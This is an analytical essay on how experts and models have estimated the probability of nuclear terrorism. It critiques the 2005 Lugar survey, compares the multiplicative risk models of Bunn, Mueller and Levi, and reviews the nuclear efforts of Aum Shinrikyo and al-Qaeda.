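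Individual respondents scored worse on average than the group's mean answer. The average of their squared answers equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Scouras puts the standard deviation of the answers at about 26 percentage points, which gives an average score of 0.085 + 0.26², or about 0.15. The four people who answered 100 percent each scored 1, and together they account for a third of that average. A group's mean always scores better than its average member by exactly the variance, so the mean's better score here is not evidence that the group knew something its members did not.

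The mean's respectable score is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If the true risk was 29.2 percent, a forecaster who knew it would score 0.085 with no attack, which had a 71 percent chance, and 0.50 with an attack, for an average of 0.21. The survey's mean beat that average only because no attack occurred.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the events he rates at 30 percent occur. Checking this takes dozens of separate events, but the 79 answers in the Lugar survey all concerned the same one. If that event does not occur, the forecaster who gave the lowest number scores best, whether or not he understood the risk. A decade without a nuclear attack has a 71 percent chance if the risk is 29.2 percent and a 98 percent chance if it is 2 percent, so it is only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower figure.

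Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, are harsher. They call the respondents' predictive ability poor and write that, for good predictions, the vast majority should have answered 10 percent or less. This judges a probability as if the outcome could have been known in advance. They also calculate that, at the rate implied by the five-year mean, the chance of no nuclear attack in fifteen years was 61 percent, and they liken such results to flipping a coin. But a forecast that gave the actual outcome a 61 percent chance has not failed.

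Booker and colleagues are more persuasive when they work out how much a decade without a nuclear attack should change someone's estimate. They apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to the spread of answers, which lowers the ten-year mean from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. They offer this only as an illustration, because they distrust the survey as a starting point. Working directly from the 26-point standard deviation gives a slightly bigger drop, to just under 20 percent.

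### The other ten-year forecasts

Lugar also asked about other kinds of attack and about the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The ten-year periods for all these questions ended by 2015.

| Event within ten years | Median | Mean | Outcome | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | None | 0.085 |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% | None | 0.158 |
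| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | None | 0.106 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% | None, on a strict reading | 0.093 |
| New nuclear-armed states | 4 | 4.0 | One at most | Not a probability |

Any forecast above zero is too high when the event does not occur, so four attack forecasts that were too high prove nothing by themselves. If the four risks had been independent, the mean forecasts would have implied about a 20 percent chance that none of the attacks would happen. But one capable group could have been behind several of them, and a shared cause like that makes a decade with no attacks more likely.

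Lugar put the combined risk of at least one such attack at "as much as 70%" over ten years and as high as 50 percent over five. He did not say how he got these figures, and Booker and colleagues write that no combination of the averages or medians produces them. But treating the four medians as independent comes close, giving 67 percent for ten years and 48 percent for five. If he calculated them this way, Lugar ignored his own warning, one sentence earlier, that the risks were not independent and should not simply be compounded.

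The chemical forecast is harder to score than the others. Booker and colleagues state that none of the attacks has occurred since 2005, but they also complain that Lugar left the words "major" and "numerous" undefined. In 2006 and 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off a series of bombs carrying chlorine. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but the blasts caused most of the deaths. In August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but Lugar had asked about terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. On a strict reading, no terrorist group killed large numbers of people with a chemical weapon in those ten years. Counting the chlorine bombs would change the score of the mean from 0.093 to 0.48.

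The forecasts about new nuclear states are the most revealing, because respondents could have guessed too low as well as too high. On average they expected four new nuclear states within ten years, and 69 of the 77 who answered expected at least two. At most one emerged. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and first tested one in October 2006, but some respondents may already have counted it as a nuclear state. The twenty-year forecasts were further off. Their mean was 7.5, and only three of 63 respondents expected fewer than two, but the count was still one or none when the period ended in 2025.

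The five-year forecasts were much better. Of 83 respondents, 65 expected one or two new nuclear states, which was about right if North Korea counts, so the group's pessimism grew with the length of the forecast. The forecasts of new nuclear states show that the same people leaned heavily towards alarm on a closely related subject, but they don't show that the nuclear attack forecast was too high by any particular amount, because a government's decision to build a bomb differs from a terrorist group's ability to get one.

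### Why the answers may have run high

Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist and one of the 85 respondents, revisited the survey in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). With the five years nearly over and no disaster, he joked that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to hold up. He was too hard on his colleagues on the nuclear question, since at least half of them had estimated the chance of an attack at 10 percent or less. To explain why people in his field were so gloomy, he cited the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in the question were those inclined to worry about it.

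In 2005, Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* offered a less charitable explanation, arguing that a greater risk makes experts' knowledge more valuable and so brings them prominence and money (quoted in an appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024). Betts's explanation doesn't depend on self-interest. People who think a danger is negligible rarely spend a career on it, and Mueller, for one, was not among Lugar's respondents. Under either explanation, surveying more experts of the same kind would not remove the error.

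Lugar also asked about budgets. Of 84 respondents, 66 thought their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Governments may have been spending too little, but a group in which no one thought spending was too high probably wasn't drawn from the full range of informed opinion.

### What a careful elicitation would have required

The statistician Jane Booker co-wrote a guide to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts, with steps to limit bias and record their reasoning. The method grew out of work on reactor risks for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a separate chapter, Booker writes that nuclear war is an especially hard subject for this method because it provokes strong feelings and experts give too much weight to the few facts they have.

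Booker and colleagues describe how such a study should work. The organisers first recruit a sample that represents the whole field, rather than people they already know, and define every important term. They ask each expert only about his or her own subject, and break a large question into smaller ones before returning to it. For each number, the expert gives a best estimate, then a low and a high one, and explains the reasoning. The organisers also test the questions beforehand and show the experts the analysis before publishing it. Interviews are better than mailed questionnaires because an interviewer can notice when someone has misunderstood a question or is repeating a received opinion.

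Lugar apparently conducted the survey by mail. Nearly all respondents answered nearly every question, from the chances of a biological attack to the number of future nuclear states, so many answers came from people outside their own field. The survey did not record respondents' reasons for their numbers. Of the 79 estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, 13 fell between 50 and 59 percent, with only one in the range just below and one in the range just above. Most of the 13 respondents probably wrote "50". Some may have judged the evidence evenly balanced and others may have meant that they had no idea, but their answers do not show which.

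The answers also varied widely, from 0 to 100 percent on the ten-year nuclear question. Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together accounted for only 8 percent of the variation. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between the people answering. Scouras thinks the survey's most important finding is that the experts disagreed, and he criticises Lugar for stressing the mean without the spread. Lugar did print a chart of the answers to each of these questions, but his summary gave only means and medians for the risk of an attack. Diller said the team had emphasised those numbers because the press would pick them up.

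Better methods would have shown why the experts disagreed, but they could not have supplied evidence about an event that had never happened. Booker and colleagues doubt that asking for these probabilities is worthwhile. They would instead ask about the most likely paths to nuclear war and how to block them. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) argue for using numbers in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, citing the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30 percent but described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

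The survey's numerical estimates are worth keeping because they let people check the predictions. Respondents were too pessimistic about new nuclear states, for example, which is clear only because Lugar asked them how many they expected. Descriptions of the most likely paths to an attack would have been more informative in 2005 but much harder to check in 2015.

### How the average travelled

Later writers often repeated Lugar's figures without his caution. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents published between 2005 and mid-2023 that cited the survey, and judged 105 of them uncritical. Some of those 105 raised doubts about the method but used the numbers anyway. Of the 94 documents that gave particular values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. The mean also matched the result of Bunn's model, which may have made writers more willing to accept it.

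Several writers also got the figures wrong. Baxter and colleagues reproduce a 2005 paper in which Edieal Pinker gave the 29.2 percent chance of a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" as the chance of one on the United States. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, announced a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act in the next decade, but Lugar's 70 percent also covered chemical, biological and dirty-bomb attacks. One blog post reported a 30 to 40 percent *increase* in the likelihood of an attack. George Willcoxon and four co-authors took more care and asked Lugar's office for the individual answers with the names removed, but the office refused, citing privacy.

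Despite the attention it received, the Lugar survey seems to have had little effect on policy. Booker and colleagues found no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that cited it, though it came up in two congressional hearings. They suspect that it mostly reinforced what experts and officials already believed. Their search may have missed private briefings, and Lugar did achieve his aim of starting a discussion.

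### Later surveys and forecasting tournaments

Since 2005 researchers have improved the survey method, but they have mostly asked about wars between states. Williams and colleagues describe a 1997 survey in which eleven nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29 percent that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and 23 interested non-experts gave 30 percent. In 2015, fifty national security experts gave a median of 5 percent for a nuclear conflict within 25 years that would kill more people than the Second World War. Lugar's median is equivalent to about 2.2 percent a year, and the 1997 experts' to about 0.7 percent. Lugar's question included terrorist attacks while the 1997 survey asked about combat, so the difference does not show that experts changed their minds.

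In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The median specialist in catastrophic risk thought there was a 1 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.5 percent. For 2100 the estimates were 8 and 4 percent.

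The institute's larger nuclear study, by Williams and colleagues, was far more thorough than Lugar's. The median participant among its 110 experts and 41 superforecasters spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

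The gap between experts and superforecasters would make sense if specialists tend to overrate the danger they study. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved by the end of a contest, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear catastrophes. The 2045 forecast will also be very hard to score, for the same reason as Lugar's. If no such catastrophe occurs, the superforecasters will get the better score, but the result will be only weak evidence against the experts, who also thought a catastrophe unlikely.

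These later forecasts can't replace Lugar's as estimates of nuclear terrorism. The National Academies note in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* that severity can range from one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several big cities. Lugar counted any nuclear explosion in an attack. Williams and colleagues set their threshold at 10 million deaths, twenty times Allison's estimate for a bomb near Times Square, so a terrorist bomb would count only if it set off a war or was followed by several more bombs. The five conflicts they asked about are all between states, such as Russia and NATO or India and Pakistan. A pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also compared experts with skilled forecasters, asking both about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon and that the conflict would then escalate.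 Its aim was to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. Either a terrorist bomb in a city or a Russian strike in Ukraine would count, so the question had the same ambiguity as Lugar's. A forecaster who thought terrorists almost incapable of getting a bomb but feared a war in Europe could have given the same answer as one who thought terrorists could get one but did not fear such a war. No such attack had happened by the 2024 deadline.

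## Models that multiply the steps to a terrorist bomb

Respondents to the Lugar survey gave numbers without reasons. An analyst who builds a model has to show his reasoning, because he splits the path to an attack into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Readers who disagree with the result can then look for the step responsible. The best-known model of nuclear terrorism is by Bunn, Allison's Harvard colleague, who had advised the White House on science. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) estimates a 29 percent chance of an attack within ten years. This equals the mean answer in the Lugar survey, but he says the match is a coincidence. He offered his inputs as "one plausible" set and invited readers to substitute their own.

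### Bunn's arithmetic

Bunn writes that earlier modellers gave every nuclear site a fixed chance of theft or made the risk proportional to the amount of material, so that doubling the sites or the tonnage doubled the danger. He instead bases the risk on the number of attempts, assuming that only a few groups want a bomb and have any chance of getting one, and that they try only occasionally. In his model, a store with enough uranium for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, and most of the risk lies at the worst-guarded sites.

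His example has two such groups. Each has a 30 percent chance in any year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or weapons-usable material, which gives 0.6 attempts a year, or about one every twenty months. A group can make an attempt in four ways.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
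| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five therefore succeeds in getting a bomb or the material for one. The group then has a 40 percent chance of turning what it has into a working device, and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is 5.6 percent (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7).

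With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade. The exponent of 0.6 is an approximation, since the number of attempts must be whole. Treating the two groups separately, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, gives 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.056)^2, or 3.3 percent a year, close to the 3.4 percent above.

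Bunn's paper contains a misprint. The line that multiplies out the routes has 0.5 for supply by a government, but his list of inputs has 0.05. His 5.6 percent chance of an attempt succeeding is correct for 0.05. If 0.5 were right, an attempt would succeed 8.1 percent of the time and the ten-year risk would be 40 percent.

### Where the inputs come from

Bunn had some evidence for the number of groups. He thought probably none qualified before the late 1980s, and that one or two did when he was writing, namely al-Qaeda and perhaps some Chechen fighters. His evidence for the frequency of attempts was the three to six known cases from the previous fifteen years. Spread over two groups, those cases imply a 10 to 20 percent chance of an attempt per group per year. His estimate of 30 percent makes sense only if many attempts went undetected.

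The odds for the four routes rest on less evidence. There was no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or convoy from outside to steal a weapon or material. Bunn found this puzzling, because some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Insiders had stolen material, but apparently never at the prompting of terrorists. Bunn found no evidence that any group had asked a government for a bomb, and conceded that his 20 percent estimate of the chance that terrorists would choose that route might be too high. He also expected readers to object to his 20 percent estimate for success on the black market, where so many sellers had offered worthless goods. He replied that hand-held detectors would make buyers harder to cheat.

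The 40 percent chance of building a working device matters most, because specialists disagree about it so widely. Bunn quotes a 1977 study for Congress, which found that a small group with a modest machine shop and no access to secret literature could potentially make a crude bomb. Mueller quotes Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who concluded that a group without a state behind it could hardly build one. Someone who agrees with them might put the chance at 4 percent, which would cut the ten-year risk from 29 percent to about 3. No other input is disputed by a factor of ten. If Bunn's black-market estimate was four times too high, for example, the ten-year risk falls only to 23 percent.

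If one attempt in five obtains a bomb or its material and groups make six attempts in a decade, as Bunn assumes, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one group gets that far within ten years, though he does not spell this out. As far as anyone knows, none of the three to six attempts in the fifteen years before 2006 did. At Bunn's odds, the chance of all of them failing is between 26 and 51 percent, so the record is consistent with his estimate. But at 0.6 attempts a year there would have been nine attempts in that period, and the chance that all nine failed is only 13 percent. Including undetected attempts therefore raises his forecast but makes the past harder to explain, unless one of them succeeded and nobody noticed.

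### How far the result moves

Bunn varied his inputs by hand. Analysts normally test a model by drawing each input at random thousands of times from a range of values, but he thought this pointless when nobody knows how likely the different values are. The table gives his variants and some others, calculated with the same formulas.

| Case | Success per attempt | Attempts a year | Risk over ten years |
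|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's main example | 5.6% | 0.6 | 29% |
| Odds of acquiring and of building both halved | 1.4% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Better security at nuclear sites | 3.1% | 0.48 | 14% |
| Stronger counterterrorism, Bunn's figure | 2.0% | 0.48 | 9.4% |
| Stronger counterterrorism, recomputed | 3.4% | 0.48 | 15% |
| Only the known attempts, low count | 5.6% | 0.2 | 11% |
| Only the known attempts, high count | 5.6% | 0.4 | 21% |
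| Every group tries insider theft | 8.4% | 0.6 | 41% |

The two counterterrorism rows differ because Bunn seems to have made a mistake. He supposes that governments eliminate a fifth of the groups and cut the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent. The number of groups falls from 2 to 1.6, and the number of attempts from 0.6 to 0.48 a year. The chance of success per attempt should fall from 0.056 to 0.034, which is 60 percent of its original value. Bunn instead took 60 percent of the yearly risk, which also happens to be 0.034, and got 0.02. The yearly risk already reflects the number of attempts, so he counted the attempts twice. With the right starting figure, the yearly risk under the policy is 1 − (1 − 0.0336)^0.48, or 1.6 percent, and the ten-year risk is 15 percent. The policy therefore cuts the risk to half, not to a third as Bunn said.

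The correction changes how better security compares with counterterrorism. In Bunn's example, security upgrades halve the chance that thefts by insiders and outsiders succeed, cut the chance of a black-market purchase by 40 percent, and deter about a fifth of attempts. That lowers the risk to 14 percent. Counterterrorism looked clearly better on his figures, at 9.4 percent, but the corrected figures are nearly equal. The comparison was not a fair test, because Bunn made up the size of each improvement. He recommended both policies.

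Counting only the known attempts lowers the ten-year risk to between 11 and 21 percent. This is the best-supported change in the table, and it leaves Bunn's odds of success unchanged. Bunn says some analysts prefer a ten-year risk of 1 percent. At 0.6 attempts a year, that would require a success rate of about 0.17 percent per attempt, one thirty-third of his estimate. He thought groups facing such poor odds would probably also make fewer attempts. He pointed out that even a 1 percent risk per decade implies an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

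### Mueller's twenty hurdles

Mueller also multiplies the chances of each step, and gets a chance of success tens of thousands of times lower. He makes the calculation in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology), where he complains that people who warn of a terrorist bomb show only that each step is "not impossible". A group might manage any one step and still have almost no chance of managing them all.

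He considers the route that most experts think is most likely, in which a group steals uranium and builds its own bomb. The group has to bribe insiders and middlemen, any of whom might betray it or sell it something useless. It has to move the uranium a long way and across borders, probably with the police in pursuit. Then it needs a well-equipped machine shop and a team of skilled and devoted people who can disappear from home without worrying anyone. The work could take months or more than a year, and all of it must be done in secret. Finally, the group has to smuggle a device weighing a ton or more into the target country, where competent accomplices must be waiting.

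Mueller counts twenty hurdles on the way to a terrorist bomb. If a group has a 50% chance of clearing each one, which he considers a heavy bias in the terrorists' favour, its chance of clearing all twenty is 0.5^20, or about one in 1.05 million. If the chance at each hurdle is one in three, which he thinks somewhat more realistic, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

The results depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the path. Bunn's model has three stages after a group decides to try: acquiring, building and delivering. Their average chance of success is about 38 percent, lower than the 50 percent Mueller gives each step, but the overall chance is higher because Bunn multiplies fewer steps.

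| Chance at each hurdle | 3 hurdles | 10 hurdles | 20 hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 1 in 3 | 3.7% | 1 in 59,049 | 1 in 3.5 billion |

If Mueller had split "set up a machine shop" into two hurdles, renting the building and equipping it, and again allowed even odds for each, his estimated chance of an attack would have halved, although the task would have been just as hard. An analyst can avoid this by raising the odds whenever he divides a step, but Mueller's 50 percent does not depend on how small the step is. Twenty hurdles with odds of about 87 percent each would give Bunn's 5.6 percent.

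Even odds are too high for some of the hurdles and too low for others. A team of amateurs may well have less than an even chance of machining uranium to the right shape, but their chance of keeping relatives from becoming suspicious is surely better than even. If ten of the twenty hurdles were even bets and the other ten had odds of 95 percent, the chance of success would be about one in 1,700. That is about 600 times Mueller's estimate but only a hundredth of Bunn's.

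Smuggling is one of the few steps with real-world figures. Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of a book by Michael Levi, cites a US Drug Enforcement Administration estimate that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. Bunn's 70 percent for delivering and detonating a bomb is at the top of that range, and Mueller's even odds for a hurdle are near the middle. But a drug smuggler can treat a lost shipment as a business cost, while a terrorist group would probably have only one bomb, so similar odds would discourage it far more.

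### Levi's ten steps

Levi had done a similar calculation before Mueller's article came out. In *On Nuclear Terrorism*, first published in 2007, Levi (2009) imagines a plot with ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. The whole plot then has a 35 percent chance of success. If the defenders double the chance of failure at each step, from 10 to 20 percent, the plot's chance of success falls to 11 percent.

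Levi wanted to show that weak defences add up, not to estimate the risk. He thought governments were wrong to dismiss measures such as border checks just because each would probably fail on its own. He argued that within a single plot, the terrorists must succeed at every stage and the defenders at only one. He was answering the common saying that terrorists need to be lucky only once while defenders must be lucky always, which the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* traces to the IRA's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984.

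Levi's 11 percent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the overall risk depends on how many groups try. His figure is almost twice Bunn's estimate. Combined with Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year, it would give a 49 percent chance of an attack in ten years, about what Allison predicted. Levi's example therefore supports his case for layered defences, but gives no reason to think the danger is small.

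### Whether the hurdles are independent

Multiplying twenty probabilities is valid if each one is the chance that a group clears a hurdle after clearing all the earlier ones. The chance that an average group would clear the same hurdle can be enormously different.

Suppose one group in ten is very capable and has a 90 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, while the other nine have slightly under 46 percent. The average chance at the first hurdle is then 50 percent, as Mueller supposes. But the capable group clears all twenty hurdles 12 percent of the time, so the chance for a group picked at random is at least 1.2 percent, more than ten thousand times Mueller's one in a million. The weaker groups fail early, so a group that reaches the tenth hurdle is almost certainly one of the capable ones.

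Whether any terrorist group is likely to succeed at every step depends on facts about particular organisations, which arithmetic cannot supply. Mueller could fairly say that no group has a 90 percent chance at any of the harder steps, but he would be arguing from what is known about terrorist groups, and the multiplication would add little.

Dependence between steps can also work against the terrorists. In another of Levi's examples, a group finds ways to halve its chance of failure at each of ten steps, from 10 to 5 percent. On its own, this would raise its overall odds of success from 35 to 60 percent. But every improvement doubles the chance of failure somewhere else, so the odds stay at 35 percent. Hiring more scientists, for example, makes the bomb easier to build but gives the police more people to notice. Levi called this the difference between a true defensive system and a set of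 separate layers. Similarly, guards who fail to prevent a theft of uranium still make every later step harder if they raise the alarm promptly.

Both kinds of dependence probably exist. A group with money, discipline and a safe base would do better than average at nearly every step, but the need for secrecy would force it to accept risks at some of them. Neither Bunn's model nor Mueller's includes a term for either effect. Bunn's formulas allow each group to have its own odds, but his example gives both groups the same odds for simplicity.

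### Routes, retries and the number of attempts

Mueller's hurdles all belong to one route. He rejects the others as even harder, because governments would not trust terrorists with a bomb and because stolen weapons have locks or are kept as separate parts. Bunn is also doubtful about governments as a source, and they account for just 5 percent of his total risk. He disagrees with Mueller mainly about theft. Mueller thinks armed theft exceedingly unlikely, since a chase would begin at once, while Bunn is thinking of sites protected by a night watchman and a chain-link fence. A clever group would look for the weakest site in the world, so average security matters less than the worst. Bunn expects groups to choose the route they think most likely to work. If they all chose insider theft and were right that it was the best route, his ten-year risk would be 41 percent.

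A group can also try some hurdles more than once. A buyer who gets worthless metal from one dealer can find another, and a machinist who spoils a casting can melt it down. If each try has even odds, the group has a 75 percent chance of clearing a hurdle in two tries and an 87.5 percent chance in three. With two tries at each of Mueller's twenty hurdles, the group succeeds about once in 315 attempts. With three, it succeeds about 7 percent of the time, slightly more than Bunn's estimate. However, many failures are final because they end in arrest or an explosion in the workshop, so 7 percent is not a realistic figure.

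In Bunn's model, the number of attempts matters about as much as the chance that each one succeeds. Doubling the chance of success per attempt raises the yearly risk from 3.4 to 6.9 percent, and doubling the number of attempts raises it to 6.7 percent. At Mueller's odds of one in a million per attempt, the number of attempts can be ignored, because it would take more than 10,000 to produce a 1 percent chance of a single attack.

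Mueller mixes yearly and per-attempt probabilities when he discusses how small a risk people should accept. He mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considered a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for a nuclear or massive biological attack and thought the odds over ten or twenty years "not the most comforting". Mueller suggests that people might relax at one in a million or one in three billion "per attempt". These figures can't be compared without knowing how many attempts are made each year. If groups made ten attempts a year, one in a million per attempt would equal the yearly risk that troubled Sunstein. Nobody believes there are that many, so Mueller's conclusion holds, but it depends on attempts being rare as well as on the hurdles.

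The chance of success and the number of attempts also affect each other. A group that expects to fail will spend its money on something else, and Mueller thinks terrorists who work through the list of hurdles will usually give up. Bunn agrees that poor prospects deter attempts, so his example of better security includes a one-fifth drop in their number. Levi, as Potter reports, stresses that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, are cautious in their tactics and dislike failure. Security is therefore more valuable than the multiplication suggests, because it lowers both the chance of success and the number of groups willing to try.

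Bunn warned of an effect in the opposite direction, because terrorists can respond to better guards by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and planning more carefully, and nobody knows the limit of their ability to do so. A probability that stays fixed while defenders improve does not account for this response.

### Whether anyone can put a number on the risk

Bunn's and Mueller's estimates of the chance that a single attempt succeeds differ by a factor of at least 58,000, or nearly 200 million if Mueller's lower estimate is used. Hobbs and Downes (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the likelihood of an attack differ by a factor of up to a billion. They attribute this to the variety of groups, routes to a bomb and defences, and to the lack of a detailed historical record. They consider nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that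 nobody can meaningfully assign it a probability, and think the numerical estimates are misleading. They suggest using models to find out where experts disagree, and studying how terrorists make decisions and adapt to security measures.

Levi's view is close to theirs, although his best-known argument is a multiplication. He preferred to study how the parts of a defence work together without assigning them numbers, which he thought were often meaningless. When he and Allison debated the likelihood of an attack on the United States, Levi doubted that anyone knew it and said the exact answer was probably not very important, because even a small chance of catastrophe deserves concern. Allison also declined to quibble over percentage points, and Lewis asked in *More Nuclear Terrorism* what the two were arguing about.

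Hobbs and Downes have a good case against quoting 29 percent as a finding. Bunn's model organises opinions, and its output can be no better supported than its weakest input. Bunn himself acknowledges that the true answer "cannot be calculated reliably", and that changing a model's structure usually alters the result far more than changing the values within it. He did not try to measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of structure.

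The numbers are still useful because they let readers find errors in the models. If Bunn had written only that better counterterrorism would "greatly reduce" the risk, nobody could have noticed that he had counted the attempts twice. Mueller's figures likewise let readers see that his result depends on treating twenty linked hurdles as if they were independent. Officials who decide how much to spend on guards also act on some view of the likelihood, whether or not they write it down.

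The size of the disagreement also matters more than Levi and Allison allowed. Cheap precautions are justified if the risk is 1 percent a decade, but not at Mueller's odds. With 0.6 attempts a year and a cost of $4 trillion per successful attack, a one-in-a-million chance per attempt gives an expected loss of about $2.3 million a year. At one in 3.5 billion, the loss is about $700. No programme to lock up uranium could justify its budget by preventing losses that small, yet Mueller accepts that efforts to reduce the danger further "may well be justified". He probably meant his sums to show how quickly the odds against an attack grow when many steps must all succeed, not to guide government budgets.

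The US Congress asked for an official view. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the request grew out of a proposal by the cryptographer Martin Hellman for a proper analysis of the risk that nuclear deterrence would fail. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published their answer in 2023. In the chapter on methods, they conclude that both quantitative and qualitative methods can help analysts assess specific components of the risk. For the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, they stress how much is uncertain, beginning with the lack of direct evidence and the complicated ways the factors depend on one another.

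This aim is narrower than Bunn's, and it suits his model better than the use people have made of it. Investigators can examine some of his inputs, such as how well a given site would resist a thief or whether a team without weapons experience could shape the metal. The experiment that the American weapons laboratories ran for Biden partly tested the second, though with the wrong kind of team. Investigators cannot similarly examine how many groups will try in the next ten years. The National Academies point out that the leaders, abilities and aims of America's adversaries have changed over the years, but Bunn's example holds all of them constant for a decade.

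## Case histories of groups that sought a bomb

Bunn thought the first groups with any chance of getting a nuclear bomb were al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both began to take shape in the late 1980s. Both later tried to get one, and good evidence survives of what they did. Analysts also name Chechen fighters and the Islamic State, but have much less evidence about them. A group that lost interest is evidence that forecasters overestimated the danger, unlike one that a government broke up in time, which is evidence that prevention worked.

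### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything forecasters feared a terrorist group might have. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a nuclear war was coming. According to Graham Allison, the group had a billion dollars in the bank, a chemical weapons factory and serious nuclear ambitions. It recruited science graduates, and in the early 1990s it claimed tens of thousands of followers in Russia, where nuclear institutes could barely pay their staff.

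Aum first tried to produce its own nuclear material, which was about the least promising route open to it. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, hoping to mine uranium there and then enrich it, but gave up the property the following year. It also made enquiries in Russia. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in 1995 that a senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, had noted down prices for a nuclear warhead, but nobody has shown that the prices came from an actual seller.

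In the RAND study *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau (2005) concluded that Russian officials seem to have been less corrupt, and Russian nuclear materials and expertise more secure, than many Western analysts had alleged. Aum was rich but obtained nothing nuclear in post-Soviet Russia, where the early forecasts had assumed a rich buyer could find what it wanted.

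The sect did make the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members released it simultaneously on five Tokyo subway trains (Cameron 1999, *Multi-track Microproliferation*). The attack killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital. The arrests that followed ended the sect's weapons work.

The evidence on Aum is strong because it comes from seized papers, trials and investigations in several countries. The sect had enough money but failed to get the nuclear material it needed, and then the police moved against it. It never began building a nuclear device, so its history doesn't directly show whether amateurs could build one. Its sarin work hints that they would struggle, because even with trained chemists and its own factory, Aum made an impure agent and found only a crude way to spread it.

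### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's first known attempt dates from Osama bin Laden's years in Sudan. A CIA commentary of January 1997, declassified with heavy cuts, mentions that his agents tried to buy uranium in 1994. A defector, Jamal al-Fadl, described such a deal to a New York court in 2001. He had helped negotiate the purchase, for $1.5 million, of a cylinder that supposedly held uranium, but he never learned what was in it or whether the sale went through. Nothing suggests that al-Qaeda obtained weapons-usable uranium, even if the sale did go through.

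Michael Scheuer, who ran the CIA's bin Laden unit, later wrote in a book that by 1996 the unit had detailed information about the "careful, professional manner" in which al-Qaeda was seeking nuclear weapons. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) quote him in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* but warn that in his book he seems to have accepted reports that others have since questioned, including one that al-Qaeda worked with Iraq on weapons of mass destruction.

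In the best-known episode, bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in the weeks before 11 September 2001 and discussed nuclear weapons with them at length. The senior scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had made his career in uranium enrichment and reactors, and neither he nor his colleague is known to have designed a bomb. They could have told bin Laden a good deal about how states produce fissile material, but he had no means of producing it.

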